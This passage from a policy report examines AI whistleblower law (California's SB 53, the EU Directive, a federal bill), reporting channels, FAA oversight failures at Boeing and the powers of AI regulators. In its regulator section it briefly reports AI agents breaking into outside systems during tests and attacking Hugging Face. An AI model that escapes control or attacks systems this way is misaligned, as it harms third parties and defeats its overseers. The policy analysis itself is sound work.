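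The timing of the dismissals looks suspicious, but it is weak evidence against OpenAI. The company dismissed the three researchers two days after signing a White House accord that committed it to work with an outside evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), which Koch wrote with two other critics of the industry, treats this as evidence that AI companies cannot police themselves. But the same work made these researchers both prominent critics and obvious suspects in the leak. They argued publicly about the readability of models' reasoning, the leak was about the readability of Astra's reasoning, and they were in regular contact with the suspected leaker, so an honest investigation would also have reached them early.

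Some other evidence would be more informative:

- **A specific reason in writing.** Privacy and legal risk may explain why OpenAI won't give the public details, but they don't explain why it would withhold them from the people it dismissed.
- **A clear rule that existed beforehand.** OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say they followed the working norms of the time. It could publish the relevant policy without revealing anything about its models.
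- **Equal treatment.** If colleagues who never criticised the company also used disappearing messages for work and kept their jobs, the explanation would look like a pretext. Only OpenAI has the records to check this.
- **A reviewer outside management.** A judge or an agreed neutral expert could read the investigation file in confidence and publish only a conclusion.

Companies have an incentive to stay vague about why they dismiss employees. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a superalignment researcher, for an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security, and said that he received an official warning from human resources for it. Because OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner what he was accused of, he could dispute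 it in public. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* suggests that the explanation made the company look worse.

The same writer accepts that OpenAI might have good reasons that it cannot share. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether these dismissals were retaliation. But OpenAI could do more than the researchers to resolve the question, since it has the investigation file and chose how much of it to explain.

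### Channels that work before anyone goes public

Aviation has the best-developed alternative. In the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program, a pilot or mechanic reports a mistake to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union. The members must agree on what to do. If they accept the report, the employee normally faces retraining at most, and neither the airline nor the FAA uses the report as grounds for punishment. The program excludes crimes, drug or alcohol use and deliberate falsification.

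This arrangement improves on a confidential form because the employee's boss does not decide the outcome alone and the FAA hears about the problem at the same time as the airline. It also protects employees who report from punishment for their own mistakes. That protection is less useful to someone who has made no mistake and wants to report a vice president. Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, has said that non-punitive reporting depends on trust, according to Air Line Pilot Podcast's *Inside Boeing's Safety Culture with Don Ruhmann*. The FAA's expert panel had found that many Boeing employees lacked that trust.

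A concern about senior managers needs a route that bypasses them, such as an anonymous line to the board. Anonymity is hard to protect in a small team, where a detailed report may contain facts that only three people know. A good system lets the board question the reporter without learning their identity, and keeps the reporter's managers out of the investigation. The board also needs staff to follow up on reports, and OpenAI's safety committee is not known to have such staff.

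The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reporting at American public companies and found that companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Better-run companies may simply attract more reports, so the hotline need not be the cause. Even so, a board has no reason to be reassured by a low number of reports, though companies sometimes fear that a busy hotline makes them look bad.

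Outside assessors could offer another route, if employees can talk to them freely. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo explained that when employees who are not on an approved list contact it, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

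OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Requiring confirmation may also stop an assessor from publishing office rumours. But an employee who wants to tell Apollo that a manager is hiding something would first have to let the company know they had been in touch.

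## What legal protection do AI whistleblowers have, and where does it stop?

An American company can usually dismiss an employee for any reason the law does not forbid. Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts, and an AI company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees who report such dangers, but not contractors. The European Union protects a wider group. In the United States, a federal bill written for AI workers has not passed.

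### Dangerous but legal

Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who took such a warning to the government, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The US has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. Most laws for private companies cover one kind of wrongdoing each. For example, AIR21 covers aviation safety, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers fraud against shareholders.

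State laws differ in which workers and reports they protect. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in every industry, but only when they report legal violations. New York's also covers contractors and reports of dangers that involve no legal violation, even if they threaten only one person, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI. A New York worker normally has to try to tell the employer before going to a public body. Since 2025, Illinois has protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger, but its definition of an employee excludes genuinely independent contractors. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, and their general whistleblower laws protect employees who report violations of them.

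### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the state's law on frontier AI. Most of it concerns what companies must publish and report to the state, but it also added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's labour law.

The chapter applies to any *frontier developer*, a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The chapter forbids all frontier developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, but requires only large ones to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

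Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53, such as a false public statement about a model's risks. Only a *covered employee*, someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks this definition could cover either anyone who works on information security or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. An employee would have to guess whether they are covered before reporting such a danger.

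To be protected when reporting a danger, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

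These conditions exclude some very serious harms. If a model helped a criminal gang shut down hospitals, the attack would not count, however many patients died, because people had directed it. Hundreds of deaths caused by a model in separate accidents might not count either. LawAI also worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can calculate how many people a new kind of risk is likely to kill. That seems right, although the law requires only reasonable cause, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected.

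SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect them for telling journalists or outside assessors such as METR about a danger. Contact with METR was one of the issues in OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals.

California's AI law requires a large frontier developer to let covered employees report anonymously through an internal channel and to update the person who reported every month. The developer must also show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. The monthly updates solve part of the problem at Boeing, where people who filed formal reports did not always hear what had happened to their reports. Luskin (2025), in *California's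 New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law with recognising the need for a secure channel and for telling employees about their rights.

Employees can use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. If the company identifies an employee who sent a sincere but poorly supported report, the law may not protect them.

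An employee who sues must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This helps employees because the company usually holds the records that would settle the question. A judge can stop a dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. Employees who win can recover their legal fees.

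The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. OpenAI, with revenue of about $40 billion a year, takes in $10,000 about every eight seconds. An employee's lawsuit is a more serious threat, but the employee has to be willing to bring it.

Legal protection depends heavily on what the employee reported, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after the executive objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused the executive of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. If the executive's warning concerned neither a legal violation nor a danger on the scale SB 53 requires, OpenAI would not have to prove its explanation under that law.

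### Does the computing threshold still catch the right companies?

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. California chose the 10²⁶ threshold to identify the most advanced developers, but a company can now apparently build some of the world's best models without crossing it.

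Anthropic's employees probably still have protection. Kaplan wrote only about released models, and only about most of them. A single model above the threshold, even an unreleased one, makes the whole company a frontier developer. The whistleblower chapter then covers dangers from any of the company's *foundation models*, meaning general-purpose models of any size.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its safety framework only for models above its threshold. If Anthropic skipped a promised test on a smaller model, it might not break the law. A covered employee who reported the omission would then be protected only if they reported it as a catastrophic danger, and other employees might have no protection.

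Employees may also find it hard to tell whether a model is over the legal computing threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model could be under the threshold after the first stage of training and go over it later. Outsiders know even less. In January 2026 LawAI listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power used for Claude models had typically been too high.

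California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. A company that matched the most capable AI systems using only smaller models would not be covered by the whistleblower chapter until the state changed the definitions.

### The European rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and suppliers' staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. California's SB 53 does not cover relatives. LawAI considers this gap a real deterrent to reporting around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

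If a worker is harmed after making a protected report, the employer also has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons, and the worker does not have to show that the report contributed to the harm. Workers can report directly to the authorities, and they can go public if official reports bring no appropriate action in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. No contract can waive these rights.

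The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and exchange messages with the office afterwards. For about the first eight months, anyone who reported a breach of the AI Act had to rely mainly on that anonymity, because the Directive did not yet protect such reports.

The Directive protects people who report breaches of the law, but not those who report dangers that break no law. This limit matters less for the most capable general-purpose models, because the AI Act requires their developers to test them and reduce serious risks, and failing to do so is a breach. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

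National courts enforce the Directive through each country's own law, so the remedies vary. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a message, but would probably have to rely on American law if their employer found out and fired them.

### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with members of both parties. The bill has no computing threshold and covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or someone at the company with the power to act.

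The bill protects reports on three subjects:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

The second of these would protect many more warnings than SB 53, since it requires neither 50 casualties nor $1 billion in damage. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, who work for groups that campaign for AI whistleblowers, welcomed it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) but want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that an employee would have to show both the danger and the company's poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. Their concern is reasonable but may be overstated, because the bill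 also protects an employee who only *reasonably believes* that the response was inadequate.

A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. At AI companies, the doubling may be worth less than it appears, because courts have not settled whether lost pay includes shares an employee has not yet earned. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose an engineer with that pay wins after a year out of work. If the court counts only the cash half, double pay is 2 × $278,500 = $557,000, the same as one year's normal pay. If it also counts the equity, double pay is $1,114,000.

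The bill also does nothing about visas. A foreign researcher who loses a job may lose the right to stay in the country long before a court decides the case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such workers stay and work while their complaints are pending.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written to the chair of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If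 Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's protections. It would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so its whistleblower chapter might also lose effect. The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

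### How other industries protect whistleblowers

The federal AI bill takes its burden of proof from AIR21, the aviation law. Vehicle-safety law and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set the same burden, and SB 53 sets a very similar one. The laws differ more on deadlines, access to a court and rewards.

| Law | Deadline to complain | When the worker can sue | Reward for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (AIR21) | 90 days | Cannot sue; can only appeal the Labor Department's decision | None |
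| Vehicle safety | 180 days | After 210 days without a decision | 10 to 30% of penalties, if they exceed $1 million |
| Securities (Sarbanes-Oxley) | 180 days | After 180 days without a decision | 10 to 30% under a separate law, Dodd-Frank, if penalties exceed $1 million |
| Federal AI bill | Probably 90 days | After 180 days without a decision | None |
| California's SB 53 | None in SB 53 itself | Immediately | None |

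Under the federal AI bill, a worker can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department. The bill applies the aviation law's procedures to those complaints, apparently including the 90-day limit. Legal 500 describes the bill's deadline as six years, and the bill does allow at least that long for some lawsuits, but an engineer who spent four months looking for another job before calling a lawyer could still lose the claim.

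Whistleblower rewards would be hard to extend to AI safety because they are paid out of penalties, and a danger that breaks no law produces no penalty. Even a 30 per cent share of the largest fine for one violation of SB 53 would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. AI workers who expose fraud against the government may already qualify for rewards under the False Claims Act, but most safety concerns do not involve fraud.

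Under the federal AI bill, as under Sarbanes-Oxley, no contract could take away a worker's rights or force a dispute into private arbitration. But a worker who doesn't know that a confidentiality agreement is unenforceable may still obey it. The Securities and Exchange Commission dealt with this by forbidding companies to use contracts or any other means to impede people from contacting it, and Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI. SB 53 already forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

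In securities law, too, a whistleblower's protection can depend on how the law defines the employer. Senators complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases because it read the law too narrowly. In many of those cases, the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries.

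### One skipped test, two workers

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its published framework to test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. The company releases a model trained above California's threshold, and two people who worked on it believe that nobody ran the test. One is a staff safety researcher, and the other is an independent contractor hired to attack the model to find its weaknesses. Both report their concern to a government body that the relevant law recognises.

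| If this law applied | The safety researcher | The contractor |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected for reporting a breach of the framework | Not protected, unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee |
| New York's general law | Protected for reporting a legal violation or a substantial danger, normally after trying to tell the company | The same |
| Illinois's general law | Protected for reporting a legal violation or a substantial danger | Probably not protected |
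| Federal AI bill, if passed | Protected if the researcher reasonably believes that the company failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger | The same |
| EU rules | Protected if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the AI Act required the test | The same |

The federal AI bill covers both workers, but in one respect it fits their concern less well than SB 53 does. The company broke a promise that California law enforces, and the only legal violations the bill covers are *federal* ones, so the workers would have to describe the missing test as a danger. They don't know whether the model is dangerous, because the test was meant to find that out, and the company could reply that it had run a cheaper test and responded appropriately. Gitau and colleagues suggest that the bill also protect reports of state AI law violations, which would solve this problem.

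The answer under California's SB 53 would also change if the model were below the threshold or if the test appeared only in an internal plan. The researcher would then probably have to show reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger. If either worker told a newspaper instead of the government, neither SB 53 nor the federal AI bill would protect them, but the EU rules might.

If an employee of an outside assessor discovers the missing test, SB 53 does not protect that person. The federal AI bill probably does not either, because the employee does not work for the AI company. The AI company could not dismiss the employee, but it could stop giving the assessor access to its models. The EU Directive suits this case better because it also protects the organisation that the whistleblower works for.

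### Trade secrets and weak claims

Employers can object that these laws make it easier to leak valuable secrets. An employee who reports a dangerous training method may have to explain how it works, and a rival could learn a lot from the report. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law and requiring officials to consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing a report with other parts of government.

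Employees who report a danger may also be sued for disclosing trade secrets. Since 2016 federal law has protected people who give trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only if they do it to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reported a danger that broke no law might therefore be protected against dismissal but have less certain protection against a lawsuit over trade secrets. The federal AI bill does not clearly solve this, because it protects only "lawful" acts, and an employer could argue that taking the documents was unlawful. The EU Directive more clearly protects a worker who reveals a trade secret, provided the worker reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach.

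Employers can also object that employees who expect to be fired for poor work will file a safety report first. OSHA dismisses most aviation complaints, though not necessarily because they are weak. Under the aviation law, which the federal AI bill largely follows here, the Labor Department can order a person who files a frivolous complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. That is unlikely to discourage a well-paid AI engineer, but the requirements of reasonable cause and reasonable belief do more to screen out weak complaints.

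One proposal from Gitau and colleagues would strengthen this objection. They want courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of their report, as California's general law already does. A company could rebut the presumption with records of poor work from before the report, but this would be harder if a manager had put off writing the problems down.

Nobody yet knows how many weak or malicious reports AI workers will make. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised yearly figures on the reports the office has reviewed under SB 53.

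## What does a regulator need to oversee a company that knows more than it does?

A manufacturer's engineers spend years on a product, while the government engineers who review it see only part of the work. A regulator can't close this knowledge gap, but it can manage it. To do so, it needs specialists who can tell when a company's analysis is wrong, access to the records behind the analysis, power to halt the product, protection for specialists who give unwelcome advice, and funding that the industry does not control.

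The FAA had capable specialists and could ground any American airliner, but its managers sometimes overruled them in Boeing's favour. Congress fixed some of the FAA's weaknesses in 2020. AI regulators are worse equipped. The European Commission can demand records and take a model off the market, but the US government still depends mostly on what companies volunteer.

### The engineers whom the FAA overruled

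*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that this had happened at the FAA, and cited three disputes inside the agency as evidence.

While the FAA was certifying the Boeing 787, one of its engineers proposed putting the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel case, because they catch fire more easily than other batteries. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to the committee, FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which decided against a case. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s gave off smoke or flames. The FAA grounded the fleet, then required a steel case vented to the outside. Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA office responsible, said his staff had known about the hazard and done the best they could with the knowledge of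 the time, but this defence is weakened by the engineer's earlier proposal of a steel case.

The second dispute concerned the cable that moves the 737 MAX's rudder. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart in flight and fragments cut the hydraulic lines to the controls. The crash landing killed 112 people. FAA rules require manufacturers to minimise the danger from engine fragments, and in 1997 the agency told Boeing that putting new engines on the 737 would require another review of how well the controls were protected. The MAX had new engines, but in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design.

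At least six FAA specialists refused to agree. DeFazio and Larsen (2019), the congressmen who led the House investigation, wrote that their staff had heard such a joint refusal was virtually unprecedented. In January 2017 a panel of other FAA staff sided with the specialists, as did the board that had convened it. The FAA certified the MAX in March anyway, and upheld its managers' position in June. The House committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had opposed that position, though its chair had said 14 at a hearing nine months earlier. The deciding manager replied that the agency had followed all its rules and procedures, but did not address the engineers' worry about the cable, which played no part in either MAX crash.

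Boeing's influence is clearest in the third case. The 787's wings are mostly carbon fibre, which conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing embedded copper foil in them to spread the current from a lightning strike. It later decided to remove the foil from most of the wing. On 22 February 2019 the FAA's certification office refused, because Boeing had not shown that lightning would ignite the fuel at most three times in a billion flight hours. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil. It appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later, according to The Chronicle's *FAA engineers objected to Boeing's removal of some 787 lightning protection measures*.

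An engineering association's study of more than 1,000 lightning strikes supported Boeing's case, finding that they rarely hit the part of the wing behind the engines. But Thomas Thorson, a senior FAA engineer, found errors in how Boeing had added up the risks and thought a corrected figure would be "potentially unsafe". In October, months after approving the change, the FAA asked Boeing to assess the risk again.

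Bahrami told the committee that manufacturers may build whatever they like at their own expense, as long as they get approval before delivering it. That is true, but a company that builds first can tell the regulator that a refusal would cost it millions and delay its customers. One FAA official thought Boeing was gaming the system in this way.

### The FAA's reply

Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA after these decisions, defended the agency at a U.S. House hearing in December 2019. He said that the FAA's procedures are designed to encourage debate, and that the managers who settle disputes are experts themselves and may have a broader view than the specialists. He denied that the manufacturer's wishes decided the outcome. He said that the system was "not broken", although communication about the MAX had been fragmented. Boeing said that it had properly considered both the rudder and the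 lightning protection and that the FAA had thoroughly reviewed them, according to HeraldNet's *New safety issues raised on Boeing 737 Max and 787 Dreamliner*.

Somebody has to settle disagreements, and a regulator that gave every specialist a veto could ground safe aircraft over one person's mistake. But that is a weaker reason to overrule 14 or 18 specialists than to overrule one. A manager with the broader view should also be able to write down why the specialists are wrong, and the committee found no substantive rebuttal in the rudder case.

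Three disputes, chosen by critics, can't show how often FAA managers sided with Boeing. A survey of the agency's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020 gives broader evidence, though only 1,814 of 7,147 people answered and dissatisfied staff may have been more likely to respond. Among those in aircraft certification, 56 per cent thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Across the whole safety organisation, 69 per cent felt comfortable reporting a concern, yet 49 per cent said they didn't report concerns because nobody would address them. Many staff apparently felt safe speaking up but thought it would achieve nothing. One respondent wrote that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want".

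The FAA had also become less inclined to punish companies. In 2015 it adopted a more cooperative policy that favoured counselling and training over fines. Government auditors cited by the House committee found that enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification office fell by 90 per cent between 2012 and 2019. Cooperation may persuade companies to admit more problems, as it does with pilots, but the auditors found that the FAA had not checked whether the policy improved safety.

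### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. Much of it responds directly to the certification of the MAX.

| Before the Act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Boeing chose its own unit members | The FAA must approve new ones |
| Boeing's procedures limited unit members' contact with the FAA | Unit members can speak directly to FAA staff |
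| Managers who pressed a unit member risked little | The Act forbids interference and provides for fines |
| No rule made Boeing disclose that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to react to MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information |
| A safety management system (SMS) was voluntary | The FAA must make one compulsory for airliner manufacturers |

The disclosure duty is probably the most valuable change, because it falls on the company and does not depend on one employee having the courage to speak up. The compulsory safety management system has been the slowest to take effect. The FAA issued the rule in 2024 and gave manufacturers until 2027 to comply.

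The evidence on how well the Act works is mixed. Even after the ban on interference, a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX, and FAA staff told the expert panel that their managers still bypassed them to make agreements with Boeing. Giving unit members direct access to the FAA does little good if managers can overrule the staff they contact, as they overruled the engineers who objected to the rudder cable.

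The FAA's own whistleblowers can go to its Office of Audit and Evaluation, which a Senate committee criticised in 2020 as not necessarily independent or impartial. The DOT Office of Inspector General later found that the office's investigations met the applicable standards but that it lacked comprehensive written procedures. The auditors also wanted the FAA to remove duties that conflicted with the 2020 Act. Besides investigating complaints properly, a regulator has to address the concerns they raise. According to an account published by the Senate Commerce Committee, FAA management agreed with the unions on a new reporting process for safety engineers but did not address the concerns the engineers had reported.

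The agency's attitude to enforcement may not have changed much at first either. In November 2021, House leaders pressed it about Boeing delivering aircraft with a sensor alert that did not work. Dickson answered that Boeing had followed its approved quality process, according to DeFazio and Larsen (2022). New penalties will not deter a company if following its own procedure is enough to excuse it.

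Staffing remains a weakness in the FAA's oversight of Boeing and other companies. In an audit of how the agency oversees United Airlines' maintenance, the inspector general blamed low inspector numbers and "ineffective workforce planning" (Broderick, *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues*). The FAA (2022) had said it was improving the model it uses to predict how many inspectors it needs, and had fully or partly adopted most of 25 outside recommendations. A better forecast helps only if the agency can fill the posts. Meanwhile, Boeing pays the unit members who do much of the checking.

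The vehicle regulator, NHTSA, has a narrower job. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency mostly steps in after a defect appears. This requires fewer examiners, but it also means NHTSA often learns about a danger from the company's own crash report.

### What AI regulators can see and stop

Governments have begun to build oversight of AI companies, with very different powers.

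| Arrangement | What the government can see | Whether it can halt a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents it demands, and the models themselves | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| US testing centre | What companies agree to share | No |
| White House accord | Nothing new | No |
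| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Audits, incident reports and warnings from licensed assessors | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe is imminent |

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains. For OpenAI, with revenue of about $40 billion a year, that would be roughly $1.2 billion.

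The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each after both companies' agents broke into outside systems during tests, and it received their answers on 24 November. It plans to open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies. A panel of outside scientists, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, advises its AI Office.

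The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts some research done before a product reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, the regulator gains authority only after the company has lost control of the model. The Commission may have a better argument under the Act's requirement that developers of the riskiest models assess and reduce dangers that arise during development. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk.

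California relies on disclosure. SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish safety information about their most advanced models and report serious incidents (Center Forward, 2026). Companies normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if somebody is in imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on that ground.

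The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements. In August 2026 the government and the leading companies agreed a new voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government did not publish the rules, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company has kept to them. The centre also lacks a secure legal footing. The Commerce Secretary created it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it. Its specialists would be in a weak position if they told a company something the secretary did not want to hear.

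### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a short accord on frontier AI. Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes in full:

- controls on what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
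- an internal team to check that these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board to receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

This is a sensible structure, close to the Three Lines Model with an outsider added. If companies adopt it fully, several of them will have more internal checking than they promised in their safety frameworks in 2025. But the auditors would check only whether the controls work "as intended", so a company whose controls were designed to do too little could still pass. The accord also does not specify who can stop a training run.

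Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The accord has no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'*. The signers accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Until then, the only risk to a company that quietly drops one of the four layers is embarrassment if someone notices.

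### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a stronger measure in the House. Their bill went to committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and has not become law.

The bill sorts developers by revenue and AI spending (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and commission a yearly compliance audit. One that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion must also hire an *independent verification organisation*, a third-party assessor licensed by the government. The assessor could see unredacted records at any time and would judge both whether the company's precautions are adequate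 and whether it follows them.

An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable if the secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. This would let the federal government stop training as well as release, a power the EU may lack.

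The burden of proof would be on the government, however. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe before anyone can fly in it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could continue its work unless the secretary found that catastrophe was imminent, and the secretary would have to justify the order if the company challenged it. The secretary is also a politician whose department promotes American business.

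The licensing rules partly address the incentives of paid assessors. Companies would still choose their own assessor, as Gujarat's factories once did, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires assessors to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives assessors a strong reason to report doubts, but it might also lead them to protect themselves by listing every possible problem, which would make the serious ones harder to notice.

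Two other provisions look weaker. The government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so it could not extend the rules to companies that build leading models with less computing power. The June draft that preceded the bill included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July summary lists none.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting about catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's office names SB 53 and laws in New York and Illinois as targets. A single set of rules would be simpler for companies, and the federal rules are stronger in some respects. For example, they would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it hurt no one. But the June draft restricted state laws for only three years, and the July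 summary includes no time limit. If a future administration chose not to enforce the federal law, states would be less able to act. Trahan's planned change, to override only weaker state laws, would remove much of this objection.

### The case for letting companies check themselves

Government review is slow and expensive. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said the FAA took 200,000 hours to certify it. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 111 years of one person's work. Major AI models come out every few months. A regulator that tried to examine each one as thoroughly would either delay useful products for years or approve models it didn't understand.

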